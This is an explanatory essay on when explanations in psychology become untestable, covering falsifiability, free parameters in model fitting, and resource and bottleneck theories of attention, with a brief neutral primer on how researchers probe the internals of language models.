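# When a catch-all explanation says nothing, and how testable models prevent it in theories of mind and machines

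## What makes an explanation empty?

An explanation is vacuous if it fits every result that could have occurred, because then no result counts for or against it. This problem arises most easily when people explain behaviour by something they cannot observe directly, such as intelligence, drive or attention. Psychologists call such a quantity a construct. A standard example is capacity, a supposed limited supply of mental processing that tasks compete for. Researchers who study artificial neural networks have adopted similar terms and face the same problem.

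Suppose a person is typing a letter at 60 words a minute, and the typing slows to 45 when a friend starts a conversation. A psychologist who holds a resource theory of attention, which treats attention as a limited capacity, might say that typing and talking together exceeded the typist's capacity. That may be true. But if the typing had stayed at 60, the psychologist could have said that the two tasks together fell within capacity. If it had risen to 65, the psychologist could have said that perhaps the conversation woke the typist up and made more capacity available. Because the explanation fits any typing speed, it doesn't help anyone predict how fast the typist will go tomorrow.

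### The dormitive virtue

In Molière's comedy *The Imaginary Invalid* (1673), a candidate for a medical degree is asked why opium puts people to sleep. He answers in mock Latin that opium has a "dormitive virtue", a sleep-making power, whose nature is to make the senses drowsy. The chorus of doctors applauds. Such jokes were popular in the seventeenth century. *La vertu dormitive de l'opium* (2012) cites Pascal's mockery of the opening power of the key and the pulling power of the hook. According to the paper, Pascal objected to powers that nobody could describe except by their results, not to causal powers in general.

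The candidate's answer has a little value. It identifies the opium as the cause, rather than the patient's expectations or the warm bed, and a test with a placebo could prove that wrong. But it leaves out how opium works, which other substances should have the same effect, and what would block it.

"Dormitive virtue" has since become a general insult for bad explanations, and it covers at least three different faults. Separating them is useful because they need different fixes.

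An explanation can be empty because it only renames the effect. For example, a typist who slows down when given a second task might be said to have "exceeded capacity". If that only means "did worse at two tasks than at one", it is harmless as shorthand, but it can't explain the slowing because it only describes it.

An explanation can also be empty because it is circular. Here the psychologist does mean a real quantity, distinct from typing speed, but can tell that it ran out only by seeing that the typing slowed. The slowdown is then the only evidence for the thing meant to explain it. To escape the circle, the psychologist needs a second measure of capacity that does not depend on the typing. MacCorquodale and Meehl (1948) gave an example from physics. Electric current can be measured by the silver it deposits, by the deflection of a needle, or by the hydrogen it separates out of water.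 No definition guarantees that these measures will agree. Their agreement is a discovery about the world, and if they had disagreed, the idea of a single "amount of current" would have been in doubt. A capacity inferred only from typing speed cannot be tested this way, because there is no second measure to compare with the first.

The last fault is to adjust the theory after each result. The psychologist predicts that talking will slow typing. When it doesn't, the psychologist says the conversation must have been too easy, and when a harder conversation has no effect either, that the typist must be unusually skilled. Any of these repairs might be correct, but if nobody checks them, the theory ends up allowing what it first ruled out. The philosopher Karl Popper accused Marxists of this. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*, he thought that Marxism had once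 made real predictions and that its followers added hypotheses to rescue it when the predictions failed, whereas psychoanalysis had been compatible with all possible behaviour from the start.

### Names for patterns and names for things

Renaming is sometimes acceptable, and MacCorquodale and Meehl's paper is best known for explaining when. They distinguished two kinds of construct that psychologists of their time were treating as one.

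An intervening variable is a convenient name for a relation among observable things. MacCorquodale and Meehl's example is electrical resistance: to give a wire's resistance is to state how much current a given voltage will produce. If the measured relation holds, the statement about resistance is true, because it claims nothing more. A hypothetical construct, such as the electron, is something supposed to exist beyond the measurements. A claim about it has what they called "surplus meaning", so it can be false even if every measured law is correct. For example, if one assumes that a gas consists of tiny elastic particles that obey the laws of mechanics, one can derive the law that pressure times volume stays constant at a fixed temperature, but one cannot derive the existence of the particles from that law.

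Their main psychological case was the learning theorist Clark Hull, who wrote the strength of a habit, H, as

H = M (1 − e^(−kw)) · e^(−jt) · e^(−ut′) · (1 − e^(−iN))

where w is the amount of reward, t the delay before it, t′ the gap between the stimulus and the response, and N the number of rewards so far. The other letters are constants. Every variable on the right is something an experimenter can set or measure, and "habit strength" is simply a name for the whole product. One could multiply out some of the brackets and give names to different groupings. MacCorquodale and Meehl counted 15 equivalent ways of doing it, and the data could not favour one over another, because all of them give the same predictions. To ask whether habit strength "really exists", on this reading, is only to ask whether the equation fits. If Hull meant a physical state of the nervous system, however, the equation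 could fit perfectly and the claim about the nervous system could still be false.

Both kinds of construct are legitimate, but problems start when a writer introduces a term as one kind and then uses it as the other. MacCorquodale and Meehl's example is Freud's libido, which may enter a discussion as a general word for basic strivings. A few pages later the writer describes it as flowing, building up behind a dam, returning to earlier channels and turning into anxiety, and uses these new properties to explain whatever was puzzling. MacCorquodale and Meehl objected that the writer adds these properties without notice whenever they are needed, and that nothing known about nervous tissue could correspond to a fluid in pipes. They therefore asked that a hypothetical construct at least be compatible with what is known at the next level down, which for psychology means the nervous system. They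 also cautioned that some undiscovered feature of the brain might turn out to have the right formal properties, so rejecting a construct on these grounds is a best guess.

Capacity can be an intervening variable or a hypothetical construct. A curve that relates the number of simultaneous tasks to performance is an intervening variable, and a researcher can call some feature of it "capacity" without claiming anything more. A store of mental fuel that tasks use up is a hypothetical construct, and brain research could provide evidence against it. Someone who presents the curve as proof of the fuel makes the same mistake as the writer on libido.

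### What a theory rules out

Popper (1962), in *Conjectures and Refutations*, traced his interest in the problem to Vienna in 1919, where admirers of Freud and of the psychologist Alfred Adler were impressed that the two men's theories could explain anything. Popper imagined one man who pushes a child into the water to drown it and another who dies trying to save the child. A Freudian could say that the first man suffers from repression and the second has achieved sublimation. An Adlerian could say that both men feel inferior and need to prove that they dare to act. Einstein's theory of gravitation, by contrast, implied that stars near the sun should appear slightly displaced during an eclipse, and it would have been in serious difficulty if Eddington's expedition had found no displacement.

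A theory can explain opposite outcomes without being empty. Meteorologists explain both rain and sunshine, but they measure pressure and humidity beforehand and use them to predict which to expect. Popper's drowning example counts against the Freudian only if the man's behaviour is the sole evidence of whether he has repressed or sublimated, in which case the explanation is again circular.

Popper held that a theory is informative to the extent that it forbids things. Its empirical content is the set of possible observations that would contradict it. In the chapter *Falsifiability* of *The Logic of Scientific Discovery*, he called these observations potential falsifiers and counted a theory as falsifiable if it has any. When the conversation starts, the typist's performance can get worse, stay the same or get better. The capacity explanation, as the psychologist used it above, allows all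 three results, so its empirical content is zero. "Talking never improves typing" rules out one result, and "Talking slows typing" rules out two. "Talking slows typing by between 20 and 30 per cent" rules out the same two and most of the third.

In practice, it matters a great deal whether a theory predicts a number or only a direction. If exact ties are rare, a prediction of "slower" has roughly an even chance of being right even when the theory behind it has no truth in it. Meehl (1990) contrasted strong theories, which predict a numerical value that a measurement can miss, with weak theories, which predict only that one group will score higher than another or that two measures will correlate to some degree. Weak theories have some empirical content, but so little that a long run of successes is less impressive than it looks.

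An idea with little content can still be useful. Popper accepted that untestable theories could be enlightening and could lead to testable ones later, but he objected to counting every observation in their favour in the meantime.

### Why one failed prediction settles little

A theory with real content can survive a failed prediction because the prediction also depends on other premises. To get from "typing and talking share a limited capacity" to "this person will now type more slowly", the psychologist needs auxiliary assumptions: that the conversation takes real effort, that typing alone already uses most of the capacity, that the typist does not keep up speed by making more errors, and that the software records keystrokes accurately. If the theory and these assumptions together imply slower typing, and the typing does not slow, then the theory or at least one of the assumptions is false,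 but logic does not determine which.

At the start of the twentieth century, the French physicist Pierre Duhem argued that a physicist can never test an isolated hypothesis, "but only a whole group of hypotheses" (quoted in Gillies, 1995, *The Duhem Thesis and the Quine Thesis*). In the middle of the century, the American philosopher W. V. O. Quine extended the argument from physics to all claims to knowledge, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* explains. Psychology is especially vulnerable to this problem, because so much depends on whether a test measures what its designers intended. Robinson, Williams, Wixted and Brady illustrate this with a measure of alertness in the Psychonomic Society's *A case study on the challenges of theory testing in psychology*. When a result goes against a broad theory, many people will keep the theory and blame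 the measure. The four psychologists call such assumptions about measurement a "protective belt", a phrase from the philosopher Imre Lakatos's account of research programmes.

Popper conceded most of this, though he is sometimes presented as having overlooked it. He required a reproducible effect, not a stray observation, to refute a theory. He also granted that a theory's wording doesn't show whether it is falsifiable, since a determined defender can always save it by adding hypotheses, changing definitions or doubting the experimenter. But we can examine how its supporters respond when evidence counts against it. Whether a theory is empty often depends on how people use it, so the same sentence about capacity can be testable in one laboratory and empty in another.

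Popper therefore accepted a new auxiliary assumption if it made the theory easier to refute than before. On its own, the excuse "the conversation was too easy" only removes a problem for the theory. But if the psychologist adds a way to grade conversations for difficulty in advance, the repaired theory predicts slowing for the hard ones and none for the easy ones, so it can fail in two ways. Popper's example of a bad repair came from the physicists Fitzgerald and Lorentz, who proposed that objects contract as they move. He thought this did little except restore agreement with an awkward experiment. He made an exception for small one-off excuses, such as a measurement error in an observation that nobody can repeat.

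### Why a good fit can mean little

Mathematics makes predictions exact, but it can also hide these faults, because most mathematical models contain free parameters. These are numbers that the modeller sets to match the data instead of fixing them beforehand.

Suppose a psychologist scores conversations for difficulty, with silence as 0, small talk as 1 and an argument as 2. A typist manages 60 words a minute in silence and 52 during small talk. A straight line has two free parameters, its height and its slope, and these two measurements determine both. The line then predicts 44 words a minute during an argument, and the typist's actual speed could prove it wrong. Letting the line bend adds a third parameter. A curve of this kind can fit all three measurements exactly whether the third is 44, 30, 58 or any other speed, so the typist's speed during an argument can't prove it wrong.

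Roberts and Pashler, in *How persuasive is a good fit?*, argued that psychologists had often taken good fits as support for a theory when they should not have. Readers also need to know which results the model could not have fitted, how firmly the data rule those results out, and whether any of them was ever likely. Roberts and Pashler added that no theory supported mainly by good fits seemed to have led to demonstrable progress. Rodgers and Rowe answered with six supposed counterexamples, including Kepler's work. The *Reply to Rodgers and Rowe (2002)* disputes all six. It argues that in the three from outside psychology, everyone could see how the data might have contradicted the theory, and that the three from psychology have various flaws. There is some risk that this reasoning could be used to count every success as more than a good fit. The reply avoids this only because one can judge,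 without knowing what became of a theory later, whether it could plausibly have failed to fit.

Noise makes the problem worse. Pitt and Myung point out in *When a good fit can be bad* that it would be reasonable to choose the model with the closest fit if measurements contained no error. Data from people and animals always contain some, because instruments are imprecise, participants differ, and each participant changes over time. A flexible model can fit this noise, in which case it will match the first set of data better but predict the next set worse. A model with free parameters can still be tested. If a psychologist sets the parameters using one group of typists and keeps them fixed for a second group, the model makes a prediction that can fail.

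### The parts of a language model

Researchers can read every number inside a language model, the kind of neural network behind chatbots, and still disagree about what those numbers mean. A model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a long list of numbers. These lists pass through a stack of layers, often several dozen, and the final output gives a probability for each possible next token. The numbers computed along the way are called activations. Each position in the text has a running list of them, called the residual stream. Every layer takes its input from this stream and adds its result back, so later layers can build on earlier ones. Within a layer, attention heads carry information from one position to another. A head gives a weight to the current position and each earlier one, with the weights adding up to one, and combines information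 from those positions in proportion to their weights. The rest of the layer processes each position separately.

To find out what activations represent, researchers often train a probe, a simple classifier that tries to predict some piece of information from them, such as whether the subject of a sentence is plural. If the probe succeeds on sentences it wasn't trained on, the activations carry that information in a form a simple classifier can extract, but the model may not use it. To find out what affects the model's output, researchers need to intervene by deliberately changing activations or components. They may switch off an attention head, or replace the activations from one input with those from another, and then compare the outputs. If the output changes, the altered part matters under those conditions. This doesn't show what the part does, because damaging almost any heavily used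 component can make the output worse.

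## How could limited attention explain any drop in performance?

Limited capacity began as a fairly specific claim about how people handle messages. In the 1950s, the psychologist Donald Broadbent proposed that people have a filter at or just before the stage where they recognise what they see or hear, and that only one stimulus at a time gets through. If two friends speak at once, a listener understands one of them and briefly holds the other's words as an unanalysed echo. Deutsch and Deutsch (1963) put the limit later, proposing that the listener takes in the meaning of both voices but can begin only one response at a time. In *Attention and Effort*, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman (1973) concluded that neither model fits the evidence, because attending to one message affects how people perceive the others, contrary to Deutsch and Deutsch, and people can divide their attention between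 messages, contrary to Broadbent.

Psychologists also tried to measure capacity in bits, the unit information theory uses for the unpredictability of a message. They treated a person as a channel that transmits a certain number of bits per second, and measured this rate for reading, driving and playing the piano. If a person has one channel with one capacity, the estimates should roughly agree. According to Kahneman, they varied too much between tasks, and between stages of practice, to be useful, so psychologists stopped using the unit, though they continued to talk about capacity.

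Kahneman's theory replaced the bottleneck with a general supply of effort that people can divide among their activities. To recognise a word or choose a key, a person needs both the relevant information and some of this effort. He compared the supply to an electric generator, which burns more fuel when somebody switches on a toaster. In his theory, effort also rises with demand, but not by enough, so performance suffers even when the total load is far below the maximum. He may well be right, but then a drop in performance doesn't show that a person has reached a limit.

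Kahneman offered a way to avoid a circular explanation. People's pupils widen when they work on something difficult, so pupil size measures effort independently of how well they do. In one experiment, he and two colleagues paid or fined people ten cents on some trials and two cents on others. The larger stakes widened the pupils slightly on an easy task and made no difference on a harder one. The difficulty of the task affected pupil size much more than the stakes did. Kahneman called the study far from conclusive, but suggested that people can't choose to put much more effort into a task than it calls for. If he was right, a psychologist can't explain every unexpectedly good result by saying participants tried harder.

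### Resources and trade-offs

In 1975, Donald Norman and Daniel Bobrow gave the supply the name "resources". Navon and Gopher (1977), in *On the Economy of the Human Processing System*, then built a mathematical theory around it, which they published in a journal in 1979. They compared a person doing several tasks to a farmer who divides land, labour and water between crops. Performance on a single task, P, is

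P = f(S, R)

where S stands for the features of the task and the person, such as difficulty and practice, and R for the resources the person puts in. Someone who is counting the hens and roosters in a barnyard can't change the light or his own skill at telling them apart, but he can decide how much attention to give to the job.

If S stays the same, one can plot performance (P) against resources (R). The resulting curve, called the performance-resource function, typically rises quickly and then flattens. On the rising part, the task is resource-limited, which means more resources would improve performance. On the flat part, it is data-limited, because the person is already doing as well as the available information allows. For example, a listener can catch more of a quiet conversation by concentrating, but some sounds are too faint to hear with any amount of attention.

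When someone does two tasks, x and y, that use the same resource, the amounts have to fit within the total supply:

R_x + R_y ≤ R_total

Each way of dividing the supply between two tasks gives a different pair of scores. The best achievable pairs form a curve called the performance operating characteristic, which shows how much worse a person must do at one task to do better at the other. Suppose a person has ten units of a resource, and each unit adds either six words a minute of typing or one correct answer in a quiz. Using all ten units for typing gives 60 words a minute and no correct answers, and an even split gives 30 words a minute and five correct answers. The curve here is a straight line because moving a unit from typing to the quiz always lowers typing by six words a minute and adds one correct answer.

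The curve bows outwards if the tasks need different mixtures of several resources. Navon and Gopher imagined a farmer for whom eggplants need five labourers per tractor and potatoes need one. If the farmer keeps moving tractors and labourers from potatoes to eggplants, each move adds fewer eggplants, because there are soon too many tractors for the labourers there. If two tasks use separate resources, the curve forms a square corner, and a person can do both at once as well as either alone.

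Navon and Gopher argued that tracing the curve properly requires keeping the tasks the same and changing only how much the person cares about each, through instructions or pay. This is more demanding than checking whether performance falls. Even then, the curve's shape can have more than one cause. Norman and Bobrow took a flat stretch as a sign that one task was data-limited. Navon and Gopher pointed out that the task might still benefit from a resource that the other task doesn't use and so can't release. A square corner is also ambiguous, because two tasks may share a resource and still not trade off if each must combine it in fixed proportions with something else that is already scarce.

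### How resource theory can fit any result

A dual-task experiment compares how well people do two tasks together with how well they do each alone. The theory above can explain every result such an experiment could give.

| Result | What a resource theorist can say | What would test it |
|---|---|---|
| Both tasks get worse | They share a resource and need more than there is | A measure of demand that doesn't come from the same drop |
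| Neither task gets worse | There was capacity to spare | Harder versions of both tasks, which should eventually interfere |
| One task stays the same however much effort it gets | That task is data-limited | Extra effort on that task alone, which shouldn't help either |
| Making one task harder leaves the other unaffected | The tasks use separate resources | Predictions about which other tasks use each resource |
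| Two tasks interfere more than their difficulty suggests | They share an additional resource | Predictions about new tasks that need it |
| The interference disappears with practice | Practice has reduced the demand | A separate measure of demand before and after practice |

All of these explanations are reasonable. The problem arises when a psychologist picks one after seeing the result and doesn't run the test in the last column.

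The theory can be tested if it allows only one resource. *The Role of Outcome Conflict in Dual-Task Interference* (Navon and Miller, 1986) discusses an experiment by Lee Brooks in which people recalled either a sentence or a line drawing while giving either spoken or spatial responses. Speaking interfered more with recalling the sentence, and spatial responses interfered more with recalling the drawing. If there were only one resource, the kind of response that used more of it should have interfered more with both kinds of recall. Brooks's result therefore contradicts the single-resource theory, and many psychologists responded by proposing several resources.

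An invented example shows what that response can cost. Suppose there are four tasks, and each adds a fixed amount to the drop in performance whenever someone combines it with another. If tasks i and j add e_i and e_j, then

drop_ij = e_i + e_j

Let the four amounts be 2, 4, 6 and 8 points on some test. The model then predicts all six drops.

| Pair of tasks | Predicted drop |
|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 6 |
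| 1 and 3 | 8 |
| 1 and 4 | 10 |
| 2 and 3 | 10 |
| 2 and 4 | 12 |
| 3 and 4 | 14 |

There are three ways to sort the four tasks into two pairs, and each of them uses every task once. The totals must therefore agree:

drop_12 + drop_34 = drop_13 + drop_24 = drop_14 + drop_23 = 20

The equalities hold whatever the four amounts are, so the data can still contradict the model even if a psychologist estimates the amounts from those data. Suppose tasks 1 and 4 together give a drop of 25, while the other five drops match the predictions. One of the totals is then 35, while the others are 20. If the measurements are accurate to a point or two, no choice of the four amounts can make the model fit.

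A resource theorist can repair the model by proposing that tasks 1 and 4 share a resource that no other pair uses, and that competition for it adds 15 points to the drop. This fits exactly, since 2 + 8 + 15 = 25. The new model still rules out some results, because the other two totals must match. But if every pair of tasks may have its own resource, the model has six extra numbers to fit six drops, so it can fit any results.

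The repair is a good one if the theorist can say what the resource is. Perhaps tasks 1 and 4 both require speech. Then the extra 15 points should vanish if people do task 1 with a keyboard, and a new task that requires speech should interfere unusually badly with both. Either prediction could fail. (A theorist could also reject the rule that the amounts simply add up, which is an auxiliary assumption, but would then need to say what rule replaces it.)

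### The soup stone

In a folk tale, a traveller tells some villagers that he can make soup from a stone. He boils the stone in water and says that a carrot would improve the flavour, then an onion, then a little meat. The villagers supply them all, and the soup is good, but the stone has contributed nothing. In *Resources: A Theoretical Soup Stone?*, Navon (1984) criticised a theory he had helped to build, asking whether resources play the same part in theories of attention as the stone does in the soup.

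Navon argued that many of the effects that psychologists attribute to limited resources are just as likely without them. He examined tests that seemed more diagnostic than the rest, which assume that making a task harder should do more damage when another task is already using part of the resource. Suppose a difficult text slows a typist by 5 words a minute in silence and by 15 during a conversation with a friend. The larger drop could come from competition for a resource, but it could also occur because the typist has to hold each difficult phrase in mind for longer, which gives the friend's words more time to get mixed up with it. Navon concluded that such tests work only under severe constraints.

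Navon traced most of the problems to the way the idea of resources reinforces itself. A psychologist who assumes that tasks compete for resources will see competition in each new case of interference, and each new case then seems to support the assumption. Navon would accept this circularity in a mere intervening variable if it helped explain and predict a wide range of results. If it didn't, he thought resources might turn out to be "excess baggage".

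A simple way to apply the argument is to delete the word "resource" from an explanation and check whether it still makes the same predictions. "Typing and talking interfere because both involve choosing words" predicts that humming will interfere with typing less than talking does. Adding that both tasks draw on a limited verbal resource predicts nothing more, unless the theorist also says something about amounts, for instance that one task can use whatever the other gives up. Fourteen years later, in *Is it processing capacity that is being defined?*, a commentary on another theory of processing capacity, Navon (1998) still questioned whether psychologists needed resource theory as a framework.

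### Interference without scarcity

Navon's alternative was that two tasks may interfere through outcome conflict, where one produces something that harms the other even though both have everything they need. He and Miller compared this to cross-talk on the telephone. Two calls can disturb each other through electrical induction between their lines even when plenty of other lines are free, so adding lines wouldn't solve the problem the way it would solve a shortage.

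Navon and Miller thought it almost impossible to tell which of the two caused any single case of interference. But they saw that one could vary the chance of a conflict while keeping each task about as difficult as before. If interference then changed, the difficulty of the separate tasks couldn't explain the change.

In their first experiment, 42 students saw words arranged in a cross on a screen. Half of them, for example, might have to say whether the left and right positions contained a boy's name, and whether the top and bottom positions contained a city. Each pair of positions held one or two words. The students answered each question by pressing one of two keys, using a different hand for each question. In some blocks they answered both questions and in others only one, but the kinds of display were the same.

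The important words were the ones that were not targets. A neutral word such as TABLE was irrelevant to both questions. CHICAGO, in one of the positions for boys' names, was also a wrong answer to the question about boys and no more like a boy's name than TABLE, but it was exactly what the student was looking for in the other positions. If the tasks only compete for a resource, CHICAGO should be no more disruptive than TABLE in a position for boys' names.

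The table shows how many milliseconds each kind of word added compared with a neutral word. The examples are for a student answering the question about boys' names, but the figures are averages across both questions.

| Word on the screen | One question | Both questions |
|---|---|---|
| Girl's name in a boys' position | 247 | 221 |
| City in a boys' position | 84 | 243 |
| State or country in a boys' position | 26 (not significant) | 123 |
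| State or country in a city position | 16 (not significant) | 227 |
| Boy's name in a city position | 12 (not significant) | 212 |
| Girl's name in a city position | 15 (not significant) | 85 |

A city name where a boy's name could appear slowed people by 84 milliseconds even when they had only one task, so this comparison isn't a perfect test. State names are better evidence because they made almost no difference when people were looking only for boys' names, but added 123 milliseconds when they were also looking for cities. If tasks interact only by using up a common supply of attention, we have no reason to expect this.

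Other results in the experiment are mixed. Resource theory predicts that making a task harder will matter more when there is a second task. Consistent with this, a second word in the relevant positions added 164 milliseconds with one question and 252 with two. But the effect of a girl's name among the boys' positions was about the same in both conditions. Resource theory also predicts that extra difficulty will hurt the harder task more than its partner, but Navon and Miller found roughly equal effects on both.

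Most of the slowdown from doing two tasks remained when no related words appeared. With neutral words in all positions, people took 969 milliseconds to answer one question and averaged 1,784 when they answered two. The kind of outcome conflict that Navon and Miller varied can't directly explain this 815-millisecond difference. They suspected that people had partly switched to answering the questions one after the other to avoid confusing them. That is plausible, but competition for a resource could also explain the difference.

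Navon and Miller designed their second experiment so that the two theories would predict different results. A new group of 120 students looked for two particular letters in one pair of positions and two particular digits in the other. People usually find a letter more quickly among digits than among other letters, so resource theory predicts that digits among the letters will make the two tasks easier to combine. Outcome conflict predicts the opposite, because those digits resemble the targets of the other task. When people did both tasks, they were 35 milliseconds faster if the distractors in the relevant positions matched the targets there, as outcome conflict predicts. But when they did one task alone, the difference was only 1 millisecond, so the usual advantage of mixing letters and digits did not appear. Navon and Miller accepted that this made the test inconclusive.

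The difference was clearer between groups. For 40 students, the letter positions never contained digits and the digit positions never contained letters. Doing both tasks slowed these students by 947 milliseconds, compared with 1,136 for the 80 students who sometimes saw a mixture.

Navon and Miller hadn't set out to study the largest effect they found. When the students who saw mixtures did both tasks, they responded 359 milliseconds faster if both answers were yes or both were no than if the answers differed. With one task, the difference was 11 milliseconds. Two matching answers don't obviously need less processing than two different ones, so a shortage of resources is a poor explanation. Navon and Miller noted that people may have found a shortcut for "both" and "neither", but that too is an interaction between the answers, not a shortage of resources. Palmer and colleagues (2025) found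 the same kind of effect with a simple detection task. Even when two stimuli were far apart, whether they called for the same response affected people judging both more than people judging one.

Resource theorists could reply that both of Navon and Miller's word tasks use a single mental dictionary with limited capacity. Navon and Miller answered that sharing a dictionary is different from competing for it. They thought that each word became fully active in the dictionary and then disturbed the other task. They hadn't shown this directly, because they measured response times and errors, not the activity of words. Their stronger argument was that theorists could make the same kind of reply to any interference. If state names interfere with a search for cities, someone could propose a separate memory for geographical names, and then another for whatever interferes next.

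Navon and Miller also pointed to people who practise reading one text while taking dictation of another until the interference largely disappears. A resource theorist has to say that the tasks now need less attention, although these people could already read and take dictation well before they practised. Navon and Miller thought it more likely that these people had learned to keep the two tasks separate.

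Outcome conflict can also be made to explain any drop in performance. Navon and Miller suggested that much of the interference they couldn't explain might come from unidentified kinds of conflict. They may be right, but attributing every unexplained drop to an undiscovered conflict is no more testable than attributing it to an undiscovered resource. *A summary of resource theories from a behavioral perspective* similarly criticizes theories of confusion and interference as too vague to predict how people would do on actual pairs of tasks. Outcome conflict did well in the experiments with names because Navon and Miller specified in advance which words should conflict.

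### A limit may not be a cause

One objection is that "capacity" only ever renamed what it was supposed to explain. Psychologists observed that people's performance is limited, redescribed this as a channel with limited capacity, and then used the channel to explain the limits. On this view, they should have started by explaining how people select what to act on, given their goals, because the limits result from that selection. Someone reaching for a cup with one hand has to ignore the other cups on the table, however much processing power is available.

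This objection is fair to anyone who infers capacity only from poor performance, but less so to the early theories. Those theories included a filter in a particular place and a capacity in bits per second, and experiments could contradict predictions based on either.

*How much "effort" should be devoted to memory?* (Mitchell and Hunt, 1989) makes a narrower criticism, which applies even if capacity is real. It distinguishes a boundary condition from a sufficient cause. The size of a suitcase is a boundary condition on what a traveller can bring. It may explain why he left his winter coat at home, but not why he packed four shirts and no socks. Similarly, a lack of capacity might explain why someone failed to remember a list. But if he had enough capacity, the amount he used doesn't explain how well he remembered the list, and the explanation has to come from what he did with the words.

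Mitchell and Hunt criticized the claim that people remember difficult material better because they put more effort into it. In many of the studies behind this claim, researchers didn't measure effort separately but inferred it from the difficulty of the task. Mitchell and Hunt imagined someone who has five minutes to read two paragraphs, one in English and one in Arabic, a language he doesn't know, and who will die if he makes a mistake on a comprehension test. The Arabic is much harder, but he will presumably use all his capacity on both, so difficulty isn't a measure of effort. When Mitchell and Hunt reviewed the experiments that did measure both effort and memory, they found only a haphazard relation between the two.

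They thought the idea of capacity was more useful for comparing groups, such as children, older people and people with depression. Researchers making these comparisons often want to know whether someone has enough capacity to carry out a process at all, and they can answer that with a boundary condition.

### Fixing the resources in advance

The best reply to the charge that resource theorists can always add another resource is to list the resources before doing the experiment. The American psychologist Christopher Wickens did this. He compared more than 50 studies to see which pairs of tasks people could combine well, and described the results in *Multiple Resources and Mental Workload* (2008). His model has four dimensions, and two tasks should interfere more if they fall on the same side of them:

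- **Stage:** perceiving and thinking use different resources from choosing and carrying out an action.
- **Code:** spatial material uses different resources from words.
- **Modality:** seeing uses different resources from hearing.
- **Visual channel:** recognising objects and reading text use different resources from sensing orientation and movement across the whole visual field.

Wickens required each of these to correspond to a known division in the brain, such as that between the visual and auditory cortex, and not just to fit the interference. MacCorquodale and Meehl had asked much the same of hypothetical constructs. Wickens also wanted each to correspond to a choice a designer could make, such as whether a car should display a message or read it aloud.

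A simple version of the model gives each pair of tasks a score from 0 to 8. Each task gets 0 points if it is automatic, 1 if it is easy and 2 if it is difficult. The pair gets another point for each of the four dimensions on which the tasks overlap. Suppose two easy tasks overlap on three dimensions, including modality and visual channel. Their score is 2 + 3 = 5. If a designer replaces the written messages in one task with spoken ones, both of those overlaps disappear and the score falls to 3. The model predicts that the tasks will interfere less when the messages are spoken, and a single experiment could contradict that prediction.

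Wickens reports a driving-simulator test in which people drove on three kinds of road while doing another task, which they heard, saw at road level or saw lower down in the car. A slightly modified version of the model accounted for 98 per cent of the variation across these nine conditions in how much responses to sudden hazards suffered, and for 92 per cent of the variation on the other task. It was poor at predicting differences in how well people stayed in lane.

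These successes are better evidence than another explanation of why two tasks interfered, but they are less precise than the percentages suggest. The scores predict which conditions should be worse and by how much relative to each other, but not how many milliseconds a driver will lose. Wickens is clear that the model isn't meant to make absolute predictions. There were also only nine conditions, and almost any theory would predict that some of them, such as busier and more winding roads, would be harder.

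Wickens gave two explanations for the model's failure on lane keeping. The first was that the version he tested didn't distinguish between visual channels, and people can use peripheral vision to stay in lane while they glance down. The second was that drivers had protected their steering at the expense of the other tasks. The first explanation has support from brain research, and it predicts that blocking a driver's view of the edges of the road should make glancing down more dangerous. The second is harder to test unless researchers measure drivers' priorities beforehand, because otherwise they can say that drivers protected whichever task didn't suffer.

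Elsewhere, Wickens's claims are broader than his model. In summarizing the evidence, he takes lower correlations between prediction and data as a sign of additional resources, the same repair used in the example with four tasks. He also describes his rivals' bottleneck theory, in which people can choose only one action at a time, as a version of multiple resource theory. Pashler (1994), in *Dual-Task Interference in Simple Tasks*, had presented evidence for such a bottleneck. If a theory of resources includes both a graded supply and a stage that handles one task at a time, evidence for either will appear to support it. The list of resources has also grown. Wickens cites work by David Boles that distinguishes 17, and he admits that finding a place in the brain for each becomes harder as the list grows. *A summary of resource theories from a behavioral perspective* warned that multiple resources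 could become "too loose a set of faculties".

Wickens accepts that confusion between tasks is a separate source of interference. Two tasks that both involve digits, for instance, can disrupt each other for reasons unrelated to resources. But much of his model could be stated without the word "resource". Half of the score counts what two tasks have in common, and Navon could read that half as a list of places where outcomes are likely to conflict. The other half is closer to a claim about supply, because it predicts that a harder task will interfere more even when the overlap stays the same. But it has only three grades of difficulty, which are too few to work out how much capacity a person has or how quickly performance should fall when a task needs more.

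## What does a capacity theory that can fail look like?

Some theories of limited capacity predict how many milliseconds of delay a second task will cause, and when it will cause none. The best known grew out of an experiment in which a person hears a tone and says whether it is high or low, then shortly afterwards sees a letter on a screen and presses the key that goes with it. Psychologists call the time between the two signals the stimulus onset asynchrony, or SOA. As they shorten it, people usually respond to the tone about as quickly as before but take longer to respond to the letter, sometimes by more than 200 milliseconds.

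This delay is called the psychological refractory period effect, after the brief period when a nerve cell that has just fired is hard to stimulate again. Pashler reviews evidence against some simple explanations of it. The delay doesn't come from clumsy fingers, because it also appears when people respond with an eye and a hand, or with the voice and a foot. It doesn't come from surprise either, at least when people have to choose between responses, because it persists when the gap between the signals is the same on every trial and almost vanishes when people can ignore the first signal.

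### One response at a time

In 1952, the psychologist A. T. Welford argued that people can choose only one response at a time. Pashler defends a version of this idea, the central bottleneck model. It divides each task into perceiving the signal, selecting a response and carrying it out. The stages of two tasks can overlap, except that a person can't start selecting the second response until they have finished selecting the first. Pashler compares this to a bank with a single teller. The second customer can fill out a deposit slip while the teller serves the first, but then has to wait.

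The time from the second signal to the second response is

RT2 = max(A1 + B1 − SOA, A2) + B2 + C2

where A is the time a person needs to perceive a signal, B the time to select a response, and C the time to carry it out. The numbers 1 and 2 refer to the two tasks. The person finishes selecting the first response A1 + B1 after the first signal, which is A1 + B1 − SOA after the second. They finish perceiving the second signal after A2. Selection of the second response starts at whichever of these moments is later, which is why the formula takes the maximum. The first response never has to wait, so RT1 = A1 + B1 + C1.

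Suppose that in both tasks A is 100 milliseconds, B is 150 and C is 100. With a gap of 50 milliseconds,

RT2 = max(100 + 150 − 50, 100) + 150 + 100 = 450

With a gap of 400 milliseconds, the first selection is over before the second signal appears, so RT2 = 100 + 150 + 100 = 350 milliseconds. The table shows what happens if one stage takes 50 milliseconds longer.

| Change | RT1 | RT2 at a gap of 50 | RT2 at a gap of 400 |
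|---|---|---|---|
| None | 350 | 450 | 350 |
| First signal harder to perceive (A1) | 400 | 500 | 350 |
| First response harder to select (B1) | 400 | 500 | 350 |
| First response slower to carry out (C1) | 400 | 450 | 350 |
| Second signal harder to perceive (A2) | 350 | 450 | 400 |
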